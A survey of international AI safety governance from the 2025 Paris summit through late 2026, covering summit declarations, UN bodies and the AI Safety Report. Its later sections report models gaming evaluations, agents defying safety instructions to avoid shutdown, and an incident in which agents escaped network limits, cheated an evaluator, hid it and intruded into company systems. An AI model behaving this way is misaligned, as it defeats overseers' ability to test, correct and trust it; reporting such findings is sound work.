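# Global institutions and AI safety frameworks after the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

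## The Paris summit and the kinds of body that can set AI safety rules

An AI safety framework is a set of principles, procedures or rules for keeping artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. AI companies write them for their own models. Governments write them too, and since 2023 have increasingly tried to do so together, through international summits, the United Nations (UN), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the G7 group of large advanced economies, technical standards organisations, the Council of Europe and the European Union (EU). In July 2026 a China-led group of states added another body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). None of these bodies has authority over all the others, and much of what they produce is voluntary.

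France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to endorse its closing statement. The statement contained little about the dangers of advanced AI, which had been the main subject of the two earlier summits.

### The harms at issue

Governments worry both about AI systems already in daily use and about the most capable general-purpose models, which they call frontier AI. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), from the first summit, covers both. The 28 countries and the EU that joined it listed bias, threats to privacy and deceptive content among the problems that need attention. They also warned that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or loss of control by its developers. They were especially worried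 about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Ministers at the second summit described more specific risks in the texts published in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They said a model could help a non-state group make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, or could evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission.

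### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Laura Caroli's *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a cap of 100 people from 30 countries. The participants, including China and the United States, agreed on an agenda under which they would build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and each country would write its own policies in response, which could differ with national law. Britain also commissioned a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. The government told the UK Parliament that it had also launched the world's first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks.

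South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders from ten countries and the EU joined a declaration with an annex on cooperation in safety science, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU joined a longer statement. China joined neither, though according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, it did not rule out taking part in future. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the summits as running on two tracks, a large one that included China and a small one for US allies, and the Seoul leaders' list fits the small one.

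The Seoul summit widened the agenda beyond safety. Leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity interrelated goals, and ministers gave each its own chapter in their statement. But the safety chapter was more detailed than anything in the Bletchley text. Ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Leading AI companies separately made voluntary safety commitments.

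By the third summit, the title no longer included the word "safety". France brought together more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, under five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. President Emmanuel Macron also used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI in France. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo from before the Paris meeting, warned that parallel initiatives could draw political attention away from the summits and let their focus drift.

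### What the Paris statement contains

The official title is "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", and the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the full English text. The signatories set six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation, without concentration of the market
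- uses of AI that benefit workers and labour markets
- AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet"
- closer coordination of international governance

The summit produced fewer concrete actions. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Chile, launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI to support projects such as shared data, computing power and training. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and called for a network of observatories on jobs. They reaffirmed an earlier UN commitment to create a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, both of which now exist.

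The statement has three sentences about safety, all in the fifth of its six numbered paragraphs, and otherwise mentions it a few times in lists of desirable qualities and topics. In those sentences, the signatories linked AI's benefits to progress on "Trust and Safety", commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised further work on transparency and on risks to "information integrity", the only risks they named in that passage. The statement does not mention weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, the safety institutes or the International AI Safety Report, which had come out about a week earlier. It also omits the threshold proposals that ministers at the Seoul summit had hoped for.

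Negotiators had settled almost all of the summit statement before the leaders arrived. A draft of 7 February, in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), matches the final version nearly word for word. The main difference is that the final version replaces a sentence on mapping existing areas of AI governance with a vaguer one taking note of discussions in other forums.

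Reports differ on how many endorsed the statement. The official list has 60 entries: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The Canadian copy and the French presidency's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (Élysée, 2025) give the same figures. CSIS gives 61 countries and regional blocs. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 73 entries because it includes the UN, the OECD, the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations. It also counts Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia, so the official list is safer to use.

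Of the 28 countries on the original Bletchley list, 22 endorsed the Paris statement. The six that did not were the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. China returned, and the number of African countries rose from three to seven.

### Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused

Vice President JD Vance, presenting the American position, told the summit he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He attacked EU rules on online content and data protection as a burden on American and smaller firms. He did not reject international rules altogether, but wanted them to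 foster AI rather than strangle it.

Accounts of the American objections to the statement's wording are second-hand and do not quite match. CSIS reported unease about multilateralism and about references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025), a commentary for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, lists existential risk (the danger that AI could end or permanently cripple human civilisation), environmental impact and a role for the UN. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the same three objections to a report in the *Times*. If the *Times* was right, the final text met one of the three American objections. It does not mention existential risk but refers to both the environment and the UN, and the draft of 7 February already treated all three subjects this way.

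The British government objected that the statement did too little. Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, wrote to another member of the House of Lords that the government agreed with much of it, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Lord Vallance (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had given Parliament the same answer five months earlier. On the day, the prime minister's office said that the statement did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Britain signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity.

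Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was difficult to pinpoint what the British government disagreed with in the text. Britain's complaint about security has a basis, since the Paris text has no equivalent of the earlier summits' passages on cybersecurity and biological dangers. Its complaint about governance is less convincing, because the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had championed, was hardly more practical about who should govern AI.

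### Retreat or widening

Many specialists in AI risk saw Paris as a retreat. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers had cut out almost all discussion of risk, with sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks held in hotels around the city and the International AI Safety Report discussed in a back room. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the official programme had no follow-up from the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

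Others welcomed the change. eTrade for all, a development partnership led by the UN's trade agency, carried an analysis that called the summit a success because it shifted attention from Bletchley's risk agenda towards innovation and the public good. In Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit*, a member of the summit's steering committee credited the wider agenda with drawing in thousands of people and hundreds of organisations. Partnership on AI helped to shape the event and appears on the longer list of endorsers, so its approval is not independent evidence. *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit*, from New America, another American think tank, is more mixed. It says the organisers made sure to include the "Majority World", meaning the countries outside the rich West, but that future declarations will need more detail on those countries' problems and more commitments initiated by those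 countries.

More countries agreed to the Paris text than to the Seoul statement, but it contains less on safety, and wider participation did not require that loss. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries wrote chapters on innovation and inclusivity and still described the risk that a model might help someone acquire a biological weapon. Agreement among twice as many countries was surely harder to reach, but the Paris text contains neither a weaker version of the Seoul thresholds nor a promise to return to them.

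Those who regretted the change disagreed about what to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it would be a mistake to steer the next summit back towards Bletchley's goals and wanted a separate process for the security risks of the most advanced models. Campos and Touzet favoured two tracks within the summits, and Torchio still thought the summits were the best hope for international coordination on safety. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the summits to end. India still hosted the next summit, which ended with a New Delhi declaration.

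### Four functions of an international body

How much a summit could have achieved, with or without American support, depends on what kind of body it is. A body may assess evidence, convene governments, set technical standards or make binding law. Suppose that governments want to stop companies from releasing any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Researchers first have to establish what current models can do and how certain the findings are. Governments then have to meet and decide whether they find the danger intolerable. A standards body has to write down an agreed way to measure the dangerous ability, so that laboratories in different countries get comparable results. Finally, a legislature, or a group of states acting by treaty, has to oblige companies to run the test and hold back any model that fails it.

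The threshold plan from Seoul involved the first two functions. Ministers had an interim scientific report and agreed on what they feared, but a summit cannot write detailed technical test methods or impose them on companies. AI safety institutes can test a model and find it dangerous, but, as Torchio notes, they are not strictly able to regulate.

| Body | Main function | Force of what it produces |
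|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Assess evidence | None; it informs policy |
| UN Scientific Panel | Assess evidence | None; its 40 experts do not make rules |
| AI safety institutes | Assess evidence, mainly by testing models; help to develop test methods | Usually advisory |
| AI summit series | Convene governments | Political promises |
| UN Global Dialogue | Convene governments | Political discussion, open to all UN member states |
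| G7 and OECD | Convene governments | Voluntary principles, codes and company reporting |
| WAICO | Convene governments | Its founding treaty binds its members |
| ISO and IEC (global standards organisations) | Set technical standards | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires them |
| CEN and CENELEC (European standards organisations) | Set technical standards | Voluntary, but can help companies to show that they comply with EU law |
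| Council of Europe | Make binding law, by treaty | Binds the states that ratify |
| European Union | Make binding law, by legislation | Binds companies and public bodies that the legislation covers |

### Declarations, treaties and what it means to sign

The Paris statement is a declaration, a political text that governments endorse without taking on legal duties, although news reports described countries as "signing" it, as they would a treaty. The two countries that refused to endorse it therefore avoided no legal duty. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that the EU's member states approved their endorsement of the statement as an "NBI", apparently short for non-binding instrument. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also groups the Paris text with the Bletchley and Seoul ones as "voluntary outcomes".

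Declarations are soft law, a category of non-binding norms that also includes guidelines and voluntary codes. Soft law may still influence conduct, for example when a legislature later copies a voluntary code into a statute.

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that is binding under international law. States usually join one in two steps. First, a state's representative signs the treaty to approve the text and signal that the state intends to join. The state must then avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not yet have to carry out its terms. Second, the state ratifies the treaty, which means it formally agrees to be bound, often after a vote in its parliament. Years can pass between the two steps, and some states that sign never ratify.

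## The summits that followed Paris

India hosted the fourth summit of the series, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first held in the Global South. China endorsed its declaration, as did the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier. In November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a separate summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Switzerland and Britain have plans for 2027.

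### How a summit text is made

A summit declaration passes through five stages. The host chooses the themes and circulates a draft. Governments then negotiate the wording, and each decides whether to endorse the result. The follow-up, if there is any, comes last.

A summit's host has the most influence at the start. India organised its summit around seven "chakras" (Sanskrit for "wheels"), translated in the declaration as "pillars". All seven appear in the preamble, and each has its own section in the body. Other governments could argue about the wording, but India set the outline, which put the dangers of AI under one of the seven headings.

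On 10 February, nine days before the date on the declaration, the secretariat of the Council of the EU sent a draft for restricted circulation to national officials on the working party for telecommunications and digital policy. The draft, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final text from the AI Impact Summit (2026), which the Indian embassy in Belgrade has posted. India corrected "complimentarily" to "complementarity", fixed a verb and changed one American spelling to a British one. The draft had a blank for the number of countries and listed the endorsers as "A", "B" and "C". The final version omits the number from the opening sentence and lists the real names at the end.

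None of these edits changes what governments agreed to. The Council's cover note describes the draft as "revised", so there was at least one earlier version, and any bargaining that changed the substance must have happened before 10 February. Paris was similar, with a nearly final text three days before the leaders met.

Observers expected the declaration on Friday 20 February, but it came out late on Saturday, according to Nolan's (2026) *Fortune* article, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Nolan gives no reason for the delay. The wording had hardly changed for eleven days, so the delay probably had more to do with who would endorse the text than with its content.

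Follow-up is the weakest stage. The governments wrote that they "look forward to continued cooperation" in turning their aspirations into action, but they set no deadline, budget or reporting duty and put nobody in charge of the projects the declaration mentions.

### The seven chakras and their voluntary projects

Each chakra comes with at least one project, and the declaration describes every project in language that rules out an obligation.

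| Chakra | Main project | Description in the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to basic AI resources | "voluntary and non-binding framework" |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI in other regions | "voluntary initiative" |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice | "voluntary and non-binding" |
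| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "voluntary and collaborative" |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging lessons on adopting AI | "voluntary and collaborative" |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers, with a playbook on workforce development | "voluntary guiding principles" |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles on resilient and efficient AI, with a playbook on infrastructure | "Voluntary Guiding Principles" |

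The text is about two pages long and uses "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times. Its verbs are also cautious. For five of the seven chakras, governments only "take note of" the main project, which in diplomatic drafting means acknowledging that it exists without approving it. They "recognize the development of" the Trusted AI Commons. The strongest phrase is about energy, where they recognise that the efficiency principles "would guide us".

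The labels are legally unnecessary in a declaration, but they make it harder to claim later that the endorsers had accepted the charter or the commons as a standard of good conduct.

### What New Delhi contains on safety

The "Secure and Trusted AI" section is three sentences long, the same length as the safety passage in the Paris statement. In the first, governments say that public trust and AI's benefits depend on secure, trustworthy and robust AI. In the second, they recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. The third is about the Trusted AI Commons and its guidance note.

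The words "safety", "risk", "harm" and "frontier" do not appear in the declaration. Governments mention "potential security aspects" of AI without naming any, so it is unclear whether they meant protecting AI systems from hackers, protecting people from AI systems, or both. Nolan's article lists ethical safeguards and transparency among the declaration's ambitions, but the text has no provision on either. It also does not mention the earlier summits, which the Paris signatories had at least commended.

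The Bletchley Declaration was much more explicit about developers' responsibilities. In it, countries affirmed that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful AI systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for their safety, including through testing. They also encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The New Delhi declaration mentions voluntary measures approvingly but otherwise assigns developers no responsibility.

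Indian firms and leading foreign developers made separate promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to improve testing in languages and cultures that AI developers have neglected. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign, and that he hoped they would begin a process leading to binding agreements.

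The language promise is somewhat relevant to safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in another language. But neither of the New Delhi promises follows up on the one companies made in Seoul, to publish frameworks for managing severe risks.

### From 88 endorsers to 91

Nolan counted 88 countries and international organisations at the summit's close. The list on the embassy's page has 89 entries: 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* gives a total of 91. *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, from the Indian government agency NeGD, confirms that the number grew but does not name the new endorsers. Endorsers can easily join late because the wording is fixed and they need nobody else's consent.

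The New Delhi list has 89 entries, about 50% more than the 60 on the official Paris list. Of the six Bletchley countries that did not join the Paris statement, all but Türkiye are on the New Delhi list. The number of African countries rose from seven to twelve. The endorsers include Russia and Ukraine, Israel and Iran, and the United States and Cuba.

### Why Washington, London and Beijing could all agree

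The American decision is the easiest to explain from the wording. The New Delhi text omits the references that American officials reportedly disliked in Paris, such as those to inclusivity, the environment and the UN. It treats AI's use of energy and natural resources as an efficiency problem, and it refers to "existing international and other initiatives" without naming the UN. It also does not use the words "governance" and "regulation".

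Much of what remained in the declaration suited American policy. In his speech to the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, rejected centralised oversight of AI. He urged countries to base their systems on American technology and build their own capabilities on top of it. The declaration's support for affordable access and rapid adoption does not conflict with that plan. On the sidelines of the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains.

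China had endorsed the Paris statement, so its agreement needs less explaining. It had further reassurance in the New Delhi text, which included promises to respect national sovereignty and laws and favourable references to open-source applications.

Britain's endorsement is harder to explain. The New Delhi text is weaker than the Paris text on both subjects Britain had complained about, global governance and national security. By its own standard, Britain should have refused again, so its endorsement supports the suspicion that the reasons it gave in 2025 were incomplete. Britain made the same choice as the United States both times, refusing in Paris and accepting in New Delhi, which is consistent with a wish to stay close to Washington but does not prove it.

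### The Bridgetown summit on AI safety

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. It was not part of the series that began at Bletchley Park. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a UN News preview, put expected attendance at about 150, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026).

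The organisers planned for pledges and calls to action, with no negotiated text, and kept military uses of AI off the agenda. This allowed a short meeting to address safety directly, but the meeting did not commit any attending government to anything.

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South's ability to use and manage AI. Participants also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies pay for shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. Each country would get a basic level of computing power without buying and maintaining its own GPUs. Xinhua reported no figures for the size or cost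 of the pools.

Investment in computing can serve safety as well as development, a connection that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, made before the summit. He said many countries cannot test models that companies developed elsewhere or prepare for incidents such as cyberattacks. He cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. Guterres added that models can be less safe in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, and local testers are most likely to notice. Investment in GPUs alone would not provide those testers.

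Mottley wanted buyers to have more power over sellers. When asked, she agreed that an AI company should bear the cost if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank, and that her government needed a "kill switch" to shut off the company's models in an emergency. She said the ability to shut them off should be a condition of the sale, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), another UN News report.

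### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

Guterres used the summit to propose a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that cannot do these things alone. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another.

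Reports describe the timetable in two ways. allAfrica quotes Guterres asking member states to "begin discussions". Xinhua reported that he urged them to develop the framework within a year, and The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) give much the same deadline. The two versions are compatible if talks start at once. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to keep governments to the schedule, but a secretary-general cannot force them to negotiate.

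The proposal also leaves unresolved what authority an overseer would have. Gill described the framework as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, not as a treaty or regulation. Guterres wants "independent and credible" oversight of advanced models. An overseer without legal powers can examine a model only if its developer agrees or a national law requires the developer to cooperate. Countries without such a law, or without a developer on their territory, would depend on the goodwill of companies or other governments.

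Guterres took a harder line with companies at the Security Council the next day. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which earned public trust because governments held the makers to account. All three industries are under binding rules, but Gill had not said the framework would be binding.

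The Bridgetown summit also drew on two narrower initiatives. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway had issued a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which 32 states and the European Commission had signed by 20 November. The Finnish minister at the summit, Lulu Ranne, said that the summit had heeded the call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. President Macron told the summit by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security, which is separate from the 2025 Paris statement. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles, which are currently voluntary, to gain access to markets.

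### Geneva and the Manchester Compact

The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, announced the dates in July 2026 (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026). In August the government chose the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: AI as a source of innovation and social progress, and its reliable and responsible development and use. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) puts the cost at about six million Swiss francs and names Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as the official responsible for carrying out the plans. Switzerland also wants developing countries to take part and rule-making to be more closely linked to science. Responsible use therefore has a larger share of the agenda than it had in New Delhi, but "trust" was also a theme in Paris, and it led to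 little on severe risks there.

Britain has chosen a different forum. It holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and India. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, relayed a report in September that Prime Minister Andy Burnham would use the position to broker a global agreement, with Britain as an honest broker. Burnham gave the details on 30 November, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The agreement would be called the Manchester Compact and would rest on four "guardrails":

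- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's main worry was AI that improves itself without human direction. Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, had told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

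The second and third guardrails overlap heavily with Guterres's framework, and both timetables run through 2027. The G20 has far fewer members than the UN, which should make bargaining quicker, but most of the countries that spoke of exclusion in Bridgetown are not members. G20 leaders' texts normally need every member's agreement. The United States would therefore have to accept independent checks on its companies, nine months after Kratsios rejected centralised oversight in New Delhi. National bodies could carry out the checks, which might make the United States more willing to accept them. Burnham did not specify in the announcement whether the compact would be a treaty or another declaration.

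### Safety content and wide endorsement

Before the New Delhi summit began, campaigners had accused the series of abandoning its purpose. The petition *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again* traced the decline through the summits' titles, from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact", and quoted the physicist Max Tegmark's remark that Paris "almost felt like they were trying to undo Bletchley". After New Delhi, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Nolan that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors with more urgency than ever. The official outcome reflected none of these discussions. The event felt to some policymakers more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering.

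The texts bear the campaigners out. The safety content shrank sharply between Seoul and Paris, and New Delhi does without the word.

Defenders of the series can reply that it now produces agreement among almost everyone instead. A safety text without the United States or China would leave out the countries where most frontier developers work. Keeping both involved is useful if a crisis makes them willing to agree on more, and countries that had no part in Bletchley now have a regular place to raise their concerns.

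The 91 endorsers of India's 2026 summit text agreed that AI should be accessible, useful and secure, and that every project to make it so is voluntary, but they agreed on nothing about safety. The United States and China had both endorsed the earlier Bletchley text, which warned of catastrophic harm, so leaving out such warnings was not always necessary to win the support of both. The American government has changed since then, and it might well have refused to endorse a similar text in 2026. If so, the wide endorsement shows how much India had to leave out, and it is weak evidence of consensus on how to control frontier AI.

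By late 2026, governments that wanted to discuss severe risks were doing so mostly outside the summit series, through the Norwegian-Finnish call, Macron's call, Bridgetown and the planned compact. Ó hÉigeartaigh had recommended a separate process after Paris, though he had in mind one rather than several. The Norwegian-Finnish call has about a third as many state endorsers as the New Delhi declaration, but it is about the control of frontier models, which the declaration left out.

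## Scientific panels that give governments shared evidence

Two expert groups give governments assessments of the evidence on AI and its risks. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park in 2023. The other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), whose 40 members started work in 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Scientific Panel. Neither group makes or recommends rules.

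### Who controls the text of the Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report began with the Bletchley summit, where governments wanted an evidence base for decisions about general-purpose AI. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). A team of more than 30 wrote the second edition, and over 100 experts contributed in all.

Governments take part through an advisory panel, to which 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated representatives. Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. China, India, Brazil and Kenya are also on the list, but the United States is not. It supported the first edition of the report, but Bengio confirmed that it declined to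 back the second.

Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then send a combined draft to the government nominees, senior academic advisers, civil society organisations and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The nominees give "technical feedback only", and the writers have "full discretion" over the content. A government can therefore argue against a finding through its nominee but cannot remove it. Britain is more closely involved than other governments because its AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, but the chair still has final responsibility for the text.

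The 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the Scientific Panel's work. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition covered.

### What the 2026 edition concluded

Bengio and colleagues found that general-purpose AI was improving quickly but unevenly. Leading systems reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, yet struggled to count the objects in a picture. Evidence for several risks had grown:

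- **Biological weapons:** several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices to develop a weapon.
- **Cyberattacks:** in one competition an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The writers could not tell whether attackers or defenders would gain more.
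- **Loss of control:** current systems lacked the abilities to escape human control altogether, but were improving in relevant areas.
- **Jobs:** early evidence showed no effect on total employment, though demand for junior workers had fallen in some exposed occupations, such as writing.

The finding with the most direct consequences for regulators was that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A government that relied on one round of pre-release tests would be taking a considerable risk. The panel's report favoured several layers of safeguards, since each sometimes fails.

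The Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may adopt measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first. Timing also limits the report itself, because its evidence ends in December 2025 and some of its findings were out of date within months.

### How the UN chose its 40 members

UN member states agreed to create a scientific panel on AI in September 2024, as part of the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly set out the details in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel is to produce one annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and shorter thematic briefs when its members think them necessary. It also updates governments up to twice a year and hears their views,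 according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. Its mandate excludes military AI.

Members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The resolution requires gender and geographic balance and requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, according to Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count*. Guterres proposed 40 of the more than 2,600 candidates after two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed them, the Inquirer reported.

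The General Assembly normally approves such a list without dispute, but the United States asked for a recorded vote. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Britain urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

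The 40 members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, so American scientists serve on a body their government opposes. Eight members are from African countries, whereas only three African governments have nominees on the Safety Report's advisory panel. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The members' terms end on 11 February 2029.

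### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Scientific Panel first met in March 2026 and wrote its preliminary report in about six weeks. It published the report on 1 July, days before governments received it at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. A full report is due in 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covered a much wider range of topics than the Safety Report, including health, education, agriculture, human rights and child safety. It found that more than a billion people used conversational AI every week, but that adoption in the Global South lagged far behind. Control over the technology was even more concentrated than its use. The panel estimated who owns the computing power, and Ressa added figures for the models at the launch, according to the UN's transcript.

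| | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models produced in 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 |

Most other countries therefore depend on systems that they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt.

The panel's best-known figure comes from a study that measured software tasks by the time a human needs for them. The study found that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every four to seven months. If an agent can do a one-hour task now, in a year it could do a task of a little over three hours at the slower rate, or eight hours at the faster one. Bengio and colleagues had reported that task length grew from under ten minutes to about half an hour in a year, which is close to the slower rate. The panel predicted that, if the trend held, agents would soon complete tasks that take programmers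 days or weeks. By December 2026, leading models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The panel's members warned that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They wrote that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that in laboratory tests some had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. They were less certain about the effects on productivity, jobs and the environment. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a favourable Chinese commentary, also lists chemical and biological misuse and the practical effect of governance tools among the gaps the members admitted.

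### The brief on agents and loss of control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. It covers an incident at OpenAI between May and July, when agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. The agents also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the brief, no human directed the individual steps. The panel drew on disclosures by both companies and an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

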